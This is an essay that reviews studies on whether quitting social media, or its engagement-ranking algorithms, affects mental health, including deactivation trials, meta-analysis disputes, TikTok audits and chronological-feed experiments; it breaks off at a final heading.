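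Many participants asked to use social media less barely cut back. *Does limiting Instagram and TikTok actually improve mental health?* (Dolan, 2026) reports four preregistered experiments by Abigail Bradley, Andrea Howard and colleagues at Carleton University, with more than 870 young adults in total. In the first three, 644 iPhone owners who averaged nearly three hours a day on social media sent in weekly screenshots of their usage records. The researchers told some of them to limit their top three social apps to 30 minutes a day for three weeks. Most of them exceeded the limit, and the groups with limits cut their use by only about 12 to 29 minutes a day and saw no improvement in mental health.

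That is good evidence against telling people to use their phones less, but weak evidence about what happens to people who actually cut down. If the 644 participants had formed two equal groups, the margin of error would have been about ±0.15 SD before any adjustment for starting scores, so the experiments could easily have missed a small benefit. A 2018 trial by Melissa Hunt and colleagues was more encouraging. After three weeks at ten minutes per platform per day, students were less lonely, and those who had started with high depression scores were less depressed. But they had averaged only about an hour a day before the trial, so they may have found it easier to comply.

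### Paying people to leave

Paying people to use social media less seems to work better than instructing them to. Before the 2018 American midterm elections, Allcott, Braghieri and colleagues recruited Facebook users through advertisements and asked how much they would need to be paid to deactivate their accounts for four weeks (*The Welfare Effects of Social Media*, 2020). About 1,660 people were willing to do so for $102 or less, and the researchers paid a randomly chosen group of them to deactivate.

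Leaving Facebook freed about an hour a day. Participants said they spent more time watching television alone and more time with family and friends. Their subjective wellbeing rose by 0.09 standard deviations, and people who were unhappier at the start gained more. They also knew less about the news and held less polarised political views. After the payments for staying off Facebook stopped, they still used it less than the control group did and put a lower value on access to it. People may therefore overestimate how much they would miss a platform until they try going without it.

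*The Effect of Deactivating Facebook and Instagram on Users' Emotional State* (Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues, 2025) reports a study about 20 times as large, which academics and Meta ran together before the 2020 presidential election. Meta placed invitations at the top of the feeds of 10.6 million adult Facebook users and 2.6 million adult Instagram users. The main samples were 19,857 Facebook users and 15,585 Instagram users who spent at least 15 minutes a day on the platform and would give it up for $25 a week.

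The researchers paid a randomly chosen 27% of each sample $150 to deactivate their accounts for six weeks, and paid everyone else $25 to deactivate for the first week only. Both groups therefore knew they were in a study about leaving social media, which should have made their expectations more alike. The comparison measures the effect of five extra weeks away. Afterwards, participants said how often they had felt happy, depressed or anxious over the past four weeks, from "never" to "all of the time".

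Some people in the six-week group logged back on. On a typical day, 15% to 20% of the group used the platform, compared with about 90% of the control group. To estimate the effect of leaving completely, the researchers in effect divided the difference in mood by the difference in use. For Facebook, the difference in use was 0.87, so the estimate of 0.060 SD below implies a raw difference in mood of about 0.052 SD.

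| Effect of leaving | Facebook | Instagram |
|---|---|---|
| Time on that platform | 37 minutes a day less | 20 minutes a day less |
| Time on all phone apps | 9 minutes a day less | No clear change |
| Happiness | 0.064 SD better | 0.044 SD better |
| Depression | 0.039 SD better | 0.026 SD better |
| Anxiety | 0.028 SD better | 0.024 SD better |
| Combined index | 0.060 SD better | 0.041 SD better |

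Both effects are small. Leaving Facebook would move someone from the 50th percentile to the 52.4th, and leaving Instagram would move them to the 51.6th. The average course of therapy or similar psychological treatment improves wellbeing by about 0.27 SD, more than four times as much as leaving Facebook. The Facebook result is unlikely to be due to chance, since its confidence interval runs from about 0.03 to 0.09 SD. The Instagram result looks convincing on its own (p = 0.016), but not after correcting for the 61 outcomes the team had planned to examine, most of them political.

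The averages may hide larger effects on some people. Women aged 18 to 24 gained 0.111 SD from leaving Instagram, and no other group of Instagram users gained half as much. On Facebook, people over 35 gained more than younger people, which few in the debate about teenagers would have predicted. The researchers had not planned these comparisons in advance. If all four groups of Instagram users benefited equally, chance would still produce differences this large about one time in sixteen. The result for young women matches a worry that predates the analysis, so it deserves more attention than an unexpected result would, but it needs replicating.

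The gains were not reliably larger for heavier users or for unhappier people, which conflicts with the 2018 result. These findings are weak evidence for or against Haidt and Rausch's claim that the danger lies in five or more hours a day, because few participants may have used social media that much. Among those who let the researchers track their phones, the Instagram control group averaged only 25 minutes a day on that app and about two hours on all social media.

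The phone records also show that people who left Instagram spent the freed time on other apps, including TikTok, YouTube, Snapchat and Twitter. People who left Facebook spent about three-quarters of the time they saved on other apps. In 2018, participants had reported spending much more of their extra time offline, perhaps because people are poor at remembering what they did with it. The Instagram experiment therefore mostly compares Instagram with other apps, and can't show what would happen to someone who replaced Instagram with sleep or football practice.

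Allcott and colleagues also used their data to test the survey methods behind most of the debate over adolescents. They ignored the experiment and estimated the effect of social media by comparing heavier users with lighter users, and then by following the same people over time. Both methods gave estimates biased in unpredictable directions, sometimes with the wrong sign. A small correlation is therefore weak evidence for either side of the debate, even if it comes from a study that tracks teenagers for years.

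Several of the researchers worked for Meta, which has also run deactivation research that it did not publish. The academics were unpaid and had the final say over the analysis and the text, and Meta could not block publication. The sample is probably a more serious limitation. Fewer than 1% of the people Meta invited completed the experiment, which excluded anyone who wanted more than $25 a week to leave. The timing may also have diluted the effect. Meta restored the accounts on 4 November, and some participants answered the final survey as late as 18 November, when they had been back for half of the previous four weeks.

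### Why the pooled estimates disagree

Most trials have only one or two hundred participants, so researchers combine them in meta-analyses. Christopher Ferguson's early 2024 review pooled 27 studies and found an average benefit of 0.088 standard deviations from using less social media, though the margin of error just included zero. Ferguson concluded that experiments should not be used to support the claim that social media affects mental health.

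Haidt and Rausch replied in After Babel's *The Fundamental Flaws of The Only Meta-Analysis of Social Media Reduction Experiments* (2024). They kept Ferguson's numbers but divided the studies by type and length. Seven of the 27 studies did not ask anyone to cut back. In most of those, people looked at or used social media in a laboratory for a few minutes, and in one, students posted more status updates than usual for a week. People who cut back did better in the ten trials that lasted at least two weeks, but worse in the four that lasted less than a week.

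Haidt and Rausch think the shortest trials measured people during withdrawal, which they say can last up to two weeks. If so, the fact that people feel worse at first is a sign that social media is addictive. They may be right, but their theory is hard to refute because they count feeling either worse or better after quitting as evidence of the same harm. People might also feel worse at first because they are bored or out of touch with their friends, and recover once they find other things to do. The longer trials may also differ from the shorter ones in other ways, such as who took part and what they had to give up. A trial that randomly assigned people to breaks of different lengths would be a better test.

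Thrul, Devkota and colleagues (2025), in *Social Media Reduction or Abstinence Interventions Are Providing Mental Health Benefits*, reached a similar result after leaving out seven of Ferguson's studies that were not trials of cutting back on social media. Breaks of less than a week made people worse off by 0.175 standard deviations, while breaks of a week or longer made them better off by 0.156. Thrul and colleagues suggest the ideal length may be about three weeks.

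Matthew Jané, who writes about statistics and professes no expertise in social media, criticised both sides. In *A Statistical Interrogation of “The Case for Causality, Part 1”* (2024), he objects that Haidt and Rausch chose their groups after the results were known, so nobody can tell how many other groupings they might have tried. Splitting the trials at two weeks also discards information about their exact length. In *Unjustifiable Methods and How I plan to fix this*, he raises similar objections to the reanalysis by Thrul's team and adds that it relied on incorrect data. The table shows how far the answer depends on which studies are included and how they are averaged.

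| Studies included | Average benefit of less social media (SD) | Margin of error |
|---|---|---|
| All 27, recalculated by Jané | 0.09 | −0.03 to 0.21 |
| Under one week (After Babel) | −0.17 | −0.28 to −0.05 |
| One week (After Babel) | 0.08 | −0.21 to 0.37 |
| Two weeks or more (After Babel) | 0.16 | 0.06 to 0.26 |
| The same multi-week trials, recalculated by Jané | 0.18 | −0.005 to 0.36 |
| Laboratory studies (After Babel) | 0.12 | −0.09 to 0.34 |

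Jané's margin of error for the longer trials just includes zero, so they don't establish a benefit as firmly as Haidt and Rausch suggest. But it also extends well above 0.21 SD, the size below which Ferguson had decided in advance that an effect was too small to matter. The longer trials therefore don't rule out a meaningful benefit from cutting back.

Jané also estimates that, across all 27 studies, 95% of true effects fall between −0.41 and 0.59 SD, a range that excludes variation due to chance. On these figures, some ways of cutting back help people considerably and others do real harm, so the average may not describe any of them well.

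This variation also affects how much a large trial counts. The standard method gives studies similar weights when their true effects appear to differ a lot. With Jané's figures, the 2018 Facebook experiment, which had 1,661 participants, would count only 1.8 times as much as the study of status updates, which had 86. That is reasonable if each trial tests something different. But researchers may be less likely to publish small trials that show no effect, in which case the published ones would exaggerate the average. Allcott and colleagues report that seven earlier deactivation experiments had an average effect of 0.11 SD, compared with 0.060 and 0.041 SD in their own two, which were much larger.

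Newer meta-analyses have not resolved the disagreement. Burnell, Meter and colleagues (2025), in *The effects of social media restriction*, pooled 32 randomised trials and found a small, variable but statistically significant benefit, which they consider only weak support for restricting use. May, Malouff and Meynadier (2025), in *Reducing Social Media Use Decreases Depression Symptoms*, looked only at depression. After correcting for unpublished studies, they found a benefit of 0.25 SD (uncertainty range 0.10 to 0.41) in ten trials with 1,491 participants.

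Part of the gap may be real, because the election experiments removed one platform and left people free to move to others, whereas many of the smaller trials restricted several at once. But the smaller trials also relied more on volunteers who knew what the researchers hoped to find. Adults who leave one platform for a few weeks will probably gain less than 0.1 SD on average. People who cut back on all social media might gain more, but no trial of that kind is nearly as large as the election experiments.

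The sceptical writer Mike Males compared the rival estimates, noted that none was above about 0.20 standard deviations, and called them all trivial. That description is fair for any one person, but small shifts can matter across a large population.

### When Facebook and broadband arrived

A natural experiment can cover a whole community and needs no volunteers. Facebook opened at Harvard in February 2004 and reached other American colleges in stages. In *Social Media and Mental Health* (2022), Braghieri, Levy and Makarin used student surveys to compare changes at colleges that had just got Facebook with changes at colleges still waiting for it.

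Braghieri and colleagues estimated that Facebook's arrival at a college lowered students' average mental health by 0.085 SD. They compared the change in mental health at colleges that had just gained access with the change over the same period at similar colleges without it, to separate Facebook's effect from anything that was making students everywhere less happy, such as a weak job market. They also found that more students reported that poor mental health had hurt their academic work, and found evidence that unfavourable comparisons with other students were the main cause of the decline.

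The estimate includes the effects of friends joining at the same time, which deactivation studies miss. It depends on the assumption that mental health would otherwise have changed at the same rate at both sets of colleges. Early Facebook also had less than a hundredth as many users as the current version and no news feed, so students had to visit one another's profiles to see what was new.

Researchers have used the spread of fast internet in a similar way. *The internet and children's psychological wellbeing* (McDool, Powell and colleagues, 2020) compared English children in neighbourhoods with different broadband speeds. Faster broadband was associated with lower wellbeing, particularly in how children felt about their appearance, and the link was stronger for girls. *High Speed Internet and the Widening Gender Gap in Adolescent Mental Health* (Arenas-Arroyo, Fernández-Kranz and Nollenberger,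 2022) used Spanish hospital records and found that mental health cases rose among adolescent girls, but not boys, as fibre connections spread.

These studies have the advantage of covering adolescents and measuring more than a few weeks of exposure. Hospital records also avoid the problem of participants trying to please the researchers. But fast broadband brings games, television and pornography as well as social media, so it is uncertain how much of the harm came from any one of them. *Social Media and Mental Health*, a review document that Haidt, Rausch and Jean Twenge maintain, lists both natural experiments that suggest harm and ones that don't.

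### Trials with teenagers

Young people who are already distressed seem to benefit from cutting back. *Limiting Social Media Use Decreases Depression, Anxiety, and Fear of Missing Out* (2025) reports a trial with 220 distressed young people, described by After Babel as college students. The researchers asked one group to limit their use to an hour a day for three weeks. That group became less depressed, less anxious and less afraid of missing out, and slept more. Thai and colleagues (2023) found in a trial with distressed youth that cutting back also improved how participants felt about their appearance and weight. This is some of the most direct experimental evidence on self-esteem, but distressed students may have more to gain than a typical fifteen-year-old.

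eMarketer's *Teen social media restrictions improved health despite social tradeoffs* describes a 2026 trial in which families tried different restrictions. An overnight curfew was the easiest to keep and produced the most consistent improvements in sleep, according to participants' own reports. A curfew leaves the evening free for friends, which may be why families found it easier to accept.

Amy Orben and Dan Lewer are leading a larger trial in schools in Bradford, England, in which groups of pupils cut down on social media together. It should show whether cutting down is easier or more beneficial when friends do it too, but there are no results yet.

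Since December 2025, Australia has required TikTok, Instagram, YouTube, Snapchat and other major platforms to take reasonable steps to keep people under 16 from holding accounts. Researchers at the University of Newcastle in New South Wales surveyed 408 adolescents aged 12 to 17 before the law took effect and again three months afterwards. According to Xinhua's *Australia's social media ban for under-16s shows limited early impact* (2026), more than 85% of those under 16 were still using restricted platforms. About two-thirds had encountered an age check, usually a request to state their age or submit a photograph. Between 15% and 19% used a fake account, and between 9% and 29% used someone else's.

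Daily use stayed about the same among 12- and 13-year-olds, fell slightly among 14- and 15-year-olds, and rose among those over 16, whom the law does not cover. If use would otherwise have risen in every age group, the law may have kept it slightly lower among those under 16. But the older teenagers are an imperfect comparison, because people tend to use social media more as they grow up.

These results measure use, not wellbeing. Ferguson (2026) argues in *The Kids Are All Right Online* that the ban was unnecessary and did not work. The early figures support the second claim, at least for the first three months, but they can't show whether the ban was unnecessary. If most children never left social media, we can't tell from their mood how leaving would have affected them.

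If 15% of under-16s did leave and each gained 0.1 SD, the average for the whole age group would rise by only 0.015 SD. A simple comparison of two equal groups would need about 140,000 adolescents to have an 80% chance of detecting that rise. It could go undetected in a study of 408 people and in most national surveys.

A ban might do more for children who have not yet started using social media. Gilbert (2026), in *Delaying children's first use of social media may protect mental health*, reports Australian research suggesting that the age of first use may matter as much as restricting access. Even if a law fails to remove a fifteen-year-old with an established account, it might still lead the parents of a ten-year-old to wait. This effect would take years to appear.

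Britain may produce clearer evidence. It passed its own ban for under-16s in June 2026, with full enforcement planned for spring 2027. *UK Study to Examine Social Media Ban's Impact on Teens* (Manga, 2026) reports that more than 300,000 young people will take part in an evaluation. That would be enough to detect even the tiny average change in the example above. According to Manchester Metropolitan University's *Impact of under-16 social media restrictions on children’s mental health* (2026), the researchers will also use two decades of data, which should help them separate the effect of the ban from trends that began before it.

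### What leaving can't reveal about ranking

All of these studies change access to one or more whole products, so none of their effects can be attributed to ranking. In the election experiments, losing friends' photographs, likes or notifications could explain the results. Losing private messages on Messenger and WhatsApp can't, because participants could still use both.

Some of the effects could occur without any ranking. Braghieri and colleagues studied Facebook's arrival at colleges, before it had a feed, and found that students' mental health got worse. If their estimate is right, profiles and friends' photographs can do harm without a ranked feed.

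However, the small effects of deactivation don't show that ranking is harmless. People who left Instagram moved to TikTok, YouTube and other apps that also rank items by predicted engagement. If ranking lowered mood as much on those apps as on Instagram, its effect would largely cancel out, and the experiment would measure only how Instagram's other effects on mood differed from those of its rivals.

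## Does the ranking algorithm itself cause harm?

To isolate the effect of engagement ranking, a researcher has to change which posts users see and in what order, while keeping their friends, notifications and pool of available posts the same. The company that runs the platform can do this easily, but hardly anyone else can, so outside researchers have mostly relied on comparisons in which many other things also change.

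Many studies compare platforms. The Guardian's *Instagram worse for mental health than WhatsApp, global study finds* (2026) reports a World Happiness Report finding that apps built around algorithm-driven scrolling, such as Instagram and TikTok, are worse for mental health than apps that put social connection first, such as Facebook and WhatsApp. But Facebook was ranking its feed years before Instagram did, so ranking can't be what separates the two groups. The Dutch diary study by van der Wal and colleagues has a similar problem, because TikTok differs from WhatsApp in almost every respect.

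Ranking can affect people by changing both what they see and how long they stay. Suppose a girl spends 60 minutes a day on a ranked feed in which 10% of the videos make her feel bad about herself, and would spend 48 minutes on a chronological feed in which 6% do. She would see 6 minutes of these videos a day on the ranked feed and 2.9 on the chronological one, a difference of 3.1 minutes. A researcher who compared only the mix of videos, assuming 60 minutes on each feed, would put the difference at 2.4 minutes.

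### How TikTok's feed responds to watch time

In an audit, researchers create accounts that behave in a known way and record what the platform recommends. *Seeking Help, Facing Harm* (Jamie, Ghasemian and Hosseinmardi, 2026) audited TikTok in the first week of January 2026 with 30 new accounts operated by software, which used a language model to recognise videos about mental health. On the first day, each account made two searches and watched seven videos after each. Half searched for phrases expressing loneliness and low mood, and half for help with depression or advice on mental health.

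Each account then scrolled through 40 recommended videos a day in one of three ways. With the two kinds of search, this made six conditions of five accounts each. No account liked a video or followed anyone, so after the searches they could influence their feeds only by how long they watched.

| Behaviour | Time on mental health videos | Time on other videos | Mental health videos as a share of the feed |
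|---|---|---|---|
| Engaged | About 32 seconds | About 7 seconds | About 45% |
| Passive | 6 to 8 seconds | 6 to 8 seconds | 16% to 20% |
| Avoidant | About 7 seconds | About 32 seconds | 11% to 13% |

Out of every 40 videos, the engaged accounts got about 18 on mental health and the avoidant accounts got 4 or 5. The wording of the searches made much less difference to the total. All the accounts began with a similar share of mental health videos on the first day. The share dropped sharply on the second day for the avoidant and passive accounts, but it kept rising for several days for the engaged accounts before levelling off.

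The searches had more effect on the kind of video that appeared. Jamie and colleagues sorted the mental health videos among the 8,727 they collected into potentially supportive ones, such as professional advice, and potentially harmful ones, such as those encouraging self-diagnosis. Engaged accounts that had searched for help received more supportive videos than harmful ones, while engaged accounts that had expressed distress received more harmful than supportive ones. Every group received some harmful videos, a minority of which concerned suicide or self-harm. Avoiding mental health videos reduced the number that appeared but did not improve the balance between supportive and harmful ones.

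One would expect these results from a ranker that depends on watch time, because the log records the same number whether a viewer stays for 32 seconds out of fear or curiosity.

Jamie and colleagues also conclude that a single day's searches have a lasting effect, because mental health videos never disappeared from the avoidant accounts' feeds. The evidence for this is much weaker, because every account in the audit made the searches, so there was no comparison group. TikTok has many videos about stress and coping, so a share of 11% may be close to what any new account gets.

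Labelling errors add to the doubt. A person checked the language model's labels on 100 videos. Its F1 score, which penalises both misses and false alarms, was 0.77 for recognising mental health content and about 0.64 for telling harmful from supportive content. If the model wrongly flagged 5% of unrelated videos, those errors would account for more than a third of a 12% share, but they could not explain the gap between 12% and 45%.

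Real viewers are also less consistent than these accounts. Few teenagers would abandon every video on any other subject after seven seconds, so most may see less than 45% in a week. But the avoidant accounts had to watch each video for about seven seconds while the software classified it, and a teenager who swiped away at once might see fewer of the videos she was avoiding.

### Which teenagers see the most

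Audits that use automated accounts can show what content users are exposed to, but not whether it harms them. *Instagram Shows More 'Eating Disorder Adjacent' Content to Vulnerable Teens*, an October 2025 Reuters story carried by Deccan Chronicle, describes an internal Meta document about a study of real teenagers. During the 2023–2024 school year, Meta's researchers asked 1,149 teenagers how often they felt bad about their bodies after using Instagram, then manually reviewed a sample of the content those teenagers had seen over three months.

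The 223 teenagers who often felt bad about their bodies saw more "eating disorder adjacent" content than the others did (10.5% of what they saw, against 3.3%). The label covered posts displaying or judging bodies as well as posts about disordered eating. These teenagers also saw about twice as much provocative or distressing content of all kinds (27% against 13.6%).

Meta's researchers wrote that they could not tell which way the causation ran, because teenagers who already felt bad might be looking for such posts. The study also grouped teenagers by how they felt after using Instagram, which makes the cause even harder to identify. A girl who follows a lot of fitness accounts has more occasions to feel bad afterwards, even if the ranker works the same way for her as for everyone else. Attributing the harm to the ranker would require separating the posts Instagram recommended from those by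 accounts the teenagers had chosen to follow, and the reported figures combine them.

Jenny Radesky, a paediatrician who reviewed the research for Reuters, thought it supported the idea that Instagram profiles vulnerable teenagers and feeds them more harmful content. The research is at least compatible with that idea. Whatever the cause, the teenagers who see the most of these posts are probably the most easily hurt by them, since experiments on body image found the largest effects in people already at risk. Meta's existing screening tools, which it built to catch posts that break its rules, missed 98.5% of the sensitive content in the study. A Meta spokesman said the research showed the company's commitment to safer products, and that since July 2025 Meta had halved the amount of age-restricted content that teenagers see on Instagram.

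A survey of English schools gives a better idea of how often pupils see such content without looking for it. *Algorithmically driven exposure to online self-harm content* (Bear, Soneson and colleagues, 2026) reports that 34.5% of 28,797 pupils aged 11 to 18 had come across content about self-harm online in the past month. Of those who said how they came across it, 66% named feed suggestions, or more than one in five of all the pupils who answered. The content included supportive material and accounts of recovery, so not all of it was harmful.

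Some pupils had searched for this content. Pupils who scored one standard deviation higher on a depression scale had 1.5 times the odds of having seen it only by accident, but 2.3 times the odds of having found it only by searching. Researchers who only count what depressed teenagers see will therefore attribute to the ranking algorithm some content that the teenagers searched for.

Teenagers describe their feeds as shaped by both their own behaviour and the algorithm's response to it. Winstone, Parsonage and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic recommendation and adolescent mental health*, interviewed 27 people in the UK aged 14 to 19, using screenshots from their own TikTok and Instagram feeds as prompts. Some said that after they paused on a video that matched a low mood, they got more like it. Others had argued with posts they objected to and then got more of those. "TikTok doesn't know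 that I'm commenting because I dislike it," said an 18-year-old. Interviewees found the "not interested" button slow and unreliable, and some said that content related to an old problem kept appearing after the problem had passed.

Comforting videos could accumulate in the same way, and some interviewees said these gave them a sense of belonging. The interviews covered only 27 volunteers, so they can't show how common either pattern is. The interviewees also couldn't see how the ranker worked, so their explanations are guesses, though the TikTok audit suggests that their guess about pausing is right.

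### The inquest into Molly Russell's death

The best-documented individual case is that of Molly Russell, a London schoolgirl who died in November 2017, aged 14. In the months before her death she viewed thousands of posts about depression, self-harm and suicide on Instagram and Pinterest, according to *Molly Russell’s family call for urgent changes to online safety* (2022), a statement from her family's lawyers, Leigh Day. Instagram began ranking its feed in 2016, around the time she joined.

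The inquest ended in September 2022. In his *Regulation 28 Report to Prevent Future Deaths* (2022), the coroner, Andrew Walker, wrote that the platforms' algorithms had sometimes led to "binge periods" of such material, some of which she had not requested. He found it likely that what she had viewed worsened her mental health and contributed to her death "in a more than minimal way". Meta's head of health and wellbeing told the inquest that most of the posts were safe for her to see, while a Pinterest executive admitted that the site had not been safe when she used it.

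Walker's conclusion is about the material Molly Russell saw, only some of which was recommended to her. She was already suffering from depression, and finding that the material contributed to her death in a "more than minimal" way does not mean that she would have lived if her feeds had been chronological. Inquests in England also cannot decide civil or criminal liability. Still, the small average effects found elsewhere in this debate can't rule out serious harm like this, because a survey of average mood would not detect it if ranking contributed to a few deaths in every million users.

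### Does the feed lower mood or follow it?

Teenagers who feel bad see more distressing content. This could be because the content makes them feel bad or because people in a low mood seek it out. Kelly and Sharot (2024), in *Web-browsing patterns reflect and shape mood and mental health*, tested both possibilities on the open web. In one study, 287 people browsed for 20 minutes a day for five days, and in another, 447 people browsed once for half an hour. Participants shared their browsing histories, and the researchers used software to score how negative the text of each page was.

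People who read more negative pages had slightly worse mental health, with correlations of 0.13 and 0.14. Many participants also rated their mood before and after browsing. Those who started in a worse mood read more negative pages, and those who read more negative pages felt worse afterwards, even after adjustment for their starting mood. In a third study, Kelly and Sharot found that manipulating the pages people saw affected their mood, and that manipulating their mood affected their browsing.

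Mood and the negativity of the pages people browse probably affect each other, but the links are weak. In the study of 447 people, a mood 1 SD lower was associated with browsing pages 0.097 SD more negative, and browsing pages 1 SD more negative was associated with a mood 0.093 SD lower afterwards. Even if both links were entirely causal, the loop would die out almost at once. A bad day that lowered someone's mood by 1 SD would lead to browsing that lowered it by another 0.009 SD (0.097 × 0.093), and the next round would lower it by less than a further 0.0001 SD.

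A ranker could strengthen the loop by responding to a few extra seconds of attention with a dozen more videos on the same theme, but it would have to strengthen it a lot to make much difference. If ranking made both links five times as strong, the loop would add 0.29 SD to the original drop of 1 SD. If it made them eight times as strong, the loop would more than double the drop. Nobody has measured these links on a ranked feed, so the size of the effect is unknown. The web studies may also understate the links, since a single rating is a rough measure of mood and one session can't show what builds up over months.

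In Kelly and Sharot's final study, showing people cues about how a page was likely to make them feel changed how they browsed and improved their mood. People on the open web can use such a cue before they click, but a short-video feed starts the next clip before they could use one.

### Chronological feeds on Facebook and Instagram

The strongest test of ranking is to switch it off for a random group of users. Andrew Guess and colleagues did this on Facebook and Instagram in *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior in an election campaign?* (2023), part of the same collaboration between academics and Meta as the 2020 deactivation study. More than 23,000 Facebook users and 21,000 Instagram users took part. For three months around the presidential election, one group on each platform saw the newest posts first, while the rest kept the ranked feed.

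People with the chronological feed spent about a fifth less time on Facebook and a tenth less on Instagram. They saw more political posts and more posts from untrustworthy sources, but less uncivil language on Facebook. The chronological feed did not significantly change how polarised they were or how much they knew about politics.

The experiment's main outcomes did not include mood, self-esteem or life satisfaction, so whether the ranking algorithm affects wellbeing remains an open question. Participants in the deactivation study reported how happy, depressed and anxious they had felt, so it is clearly practical to collect the same reports in a ranking experiment.

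Even if the experiment had included those questions, it might not have detected an effect. Leaving Facebook entirely improved emotional state by 0.060 SD. If the benefit were proportional to time, spending a fifth less time there would improve it by 0.012 SD. The margin of error in an experiment of this size is about ±0.03 SD before any adjustment for how people felt at the start. A benefit from a chronological feed would be clearly detectable only if the feed also made each minute on Facebook noticeably better.

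The comparison had other limits. The participants were adults. Meta took emergency measures against misinformation during the election, as Chhandak Bagchi and colleagues pointed out in 2024, so the ranked feed differed somewhat from the usual one. And three months of chronological posts can't undo the ranker's years of influence on whom people followed.

An experiment on X suggests that this last problem is real. In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (2026), Germain Gauthier and colleagues randomly assigned American users to a ranked or a chronological feed for seven weeks in 2023. Users who moved from a chronological to a ranked feed became somewhat more conservative, but moving in the other direction had no comparable effect. The ranked feed had led people to follow conservative activists, and they kept following those accounts after switching to a chronological feed. If the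 same happens with content that affects self-esteem, a girl who switches to a chronological feed at 16 will still see the fitness influencers that a ranked feed led her to follow at 14.

### Twitter's ranking, tweet by tweet

Another approach is to show the same person posts from each feed. *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli et al., 2023) did this with about 800 American Twitter users. A browser extension collected tweets from each person's ranked timeline and from a timeline of the newest tweets by accounts they followed. Participants then answered questions about each tweet, including what emotions its author was expressing and whether they wanted to see more tweets like it.

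| Ranked tweets compared with chronological ones | Difference (SD) |
|---|---|
| Anger expressed by the author | +0.47 |
| Anxiety expressed by the author | +0.23 |
| Sadness expressed by the author | +0.22 |
| Hostility to the other political side | +0.24 |
| Reader's feelings about the other side | −0.17 |
| Reader's feelings about their own side | +0.08 |
| Reader wants more tweets like this (all tweets) | +0.06 |
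| Reader wants more tweets like this (political tweets) | −0.18 |

If anger follows a bell curve, the average ranked tweet was angrier than about 68% of chronological tweets. Users still liked the ranked selection slightly better overall, and preferred the chronological one only for political tweets. This fits the idea that engagement indicates value reasonably well for ordinary posts but poorly for posts that provoke arguments.

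Each reader judged both sets of tweets, so the design isolates the effect of the choice of tweets well. It provides weaker evidence of harm, because the experiment was too short to show whether an angry tweet leaves its reader in a worse mood an hour later. The ranked timeline also included tweets from strangers, so the comparison cannot separate the effect of the order from the effect of the wider pool. X has since cut the weight on replies, which may have reduced the advantage of tweets that start quarrels.

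### Would fewer angry posts improve mood?

*Social Media Toxicity and Mental Health* (Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Capozza and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment with 664 people who used social media on desktop computers. For six weeks, a browser extension hid posts and comments above a set level of toxicity for a randomly chosen group, who otherwise used the same platforms as before. One round took place during the 2024 American election campaign and another outside it.

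Hiding the toxic posts raised symptoms of anxiety and depression by 0.15 SD and increased the share of people with at least moderate symptoms by about 12 percentage points. Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues also found signs that participants had become lonelier, perhaps because the extension removed parts of conversations they had been following. Participants also thought less well of their own morals compared with other people's. Reading toxic comments may have helped them feel decent by comparison.

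One surprising result from 664 people is limited evidence. If they were split into two equal groups, the margin of error would be about ±0.15 SD before any adjustment for starting symptoms, as large as the effect itself. The two results are also hard to reconcile. If symptoms follow a bell curve and everyone's rise by 0.15 SD, at most 6% of people will cross any given cut-off, half the reported figure. Either the filter affected people near the cut-off much more than others, or chance inflated the 12 points.

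The experiment changed what people saw without changing the platform's ranker, so it does not test ranking directly. But it does weaken an argument that critics of ranking often make, that the ranker makes people unhappy because it promotes nasty posts, without checking whether those posts make people unhappy. Upsetting political posts may also affect people differently from flattering photographs of strangers, and self-esteem is more likely to depend on the photographs.

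### Instagram's switch to ranking in 2016

The most direct evidence on teenagers' mental health comes from a natural experiment created in 2016, when Instagram switched from showing posts newest first to ranking them. In *The Dark Side of Social Media*, a working paper from the economics research network CESifo, Mandile (2025) used data from a Dutch panel, whose members are surveyed repeatedly, to compare changes in mental health between people with an Instagram account and people with accounts only on other platforms. Braghieri and colleagues made a similar comparison between colleges with and without Facebook.

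Mandile found that ranking worsened teenagers' mental health. The evidence suggested that this happened because teenagers compared themselves unfavourably with other people. Braghieri and colleagues had also pointed to comparison. Falling stigma or a greater willingness to report problems did not seem to explain Mandile's result.

Instagram's 2016 switch to a ranked feed isolates the effect of order unusually well, because at first it only rearranged posts from accounts that people already followed. Order matters a great deal when people don't reach the end of their feeds, and Instagram said at the time that people missed 70% of the posts in theirs. If a ranker puts the most engaging 30% at the top, those posts will average 1.16 SD above the mean in predicted engagement. If predicted engagement correlates at 0.3 with the attractiveness of the people in the photographs, the people in the top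 posts will be 0.35 SD more attractive than average (1.16 × 0.3). A teenager who sees only those posts could start to feel less attractive than her friends, even though neither she nor they had changed.

However, this method cannot separate the effect of ranking from anything else that affected Instagram's users but not the comparison group. In August 2016 Instagram also launched Stories, photos and videos that disappear after a day, which gave people a new reason to check the app constantly. Instagram was growing fast, so its users were gaining friends to compare themselves with. People who choose Instagram may also differ from people who don't in ways that matter more as they get older. Finally, the comparison group saw ranked posts too, because Facebook already ranked its feed. If ranking is harmful on both platforms, the comparison would tend to understate the harm.

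The Dutch panel interviews people aged 16 and over, so the result concerns older teenagers and can't show how ranking affects a 13-year-old. The study covers only one country and one platform, so it needs replication, ideally in a place where Instagram introduced ranking and Stories at clearly different times.

### How much of the harm is due to ranking?

No study supports a percentage for the share of harm caused by ranking, and subtracting one study's estimate from another's doesn't give a valid one. Facebook lowered students' mental health by 0.085 SD when it had no ranked feed, and leaving a ranked Facebook in 2020 improved adults' emotional state by 0.060 SD. Subtracting these would imply that ranking made Facebook better for people, but the studies covered different people, used different questionnaires and took place some fifteen years apart. People who left Facebook in 2020 also spent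 much of the time they freed up on other ranked apps.

The evidence is strongest for ranking's immediate effects. Ranking clearly changes what people see, and on TikTok a little extra watch time is enough to fill a feed with one subject. It also keeps people on the platform for longer, as the experiments on Facebook and Instagram showed. The evidence that these effects lower self-esteem or mood comes mainly from Mandile's study and laboratory work on comparison, and the experiment with toxic posts showed that a plausible link may not hold when tested.

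For the average adult, switching one platform to a chronological feed probably has a small effect, because leaving that platform altogether has a small effect. The effect of switching could still be larger than that of leaving, because people who leave Instagram also lose news from their friends, and that loss could cancel out a benefit from escaping the ranking. These results also provide little evidence about teenagers who are already distressed. Those teenagers seem to be shown more of the content that might hurt them, and no published trial has randomly assigned half of them to a feed without engagement ranking and followed their mental health.

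### What platform data could show

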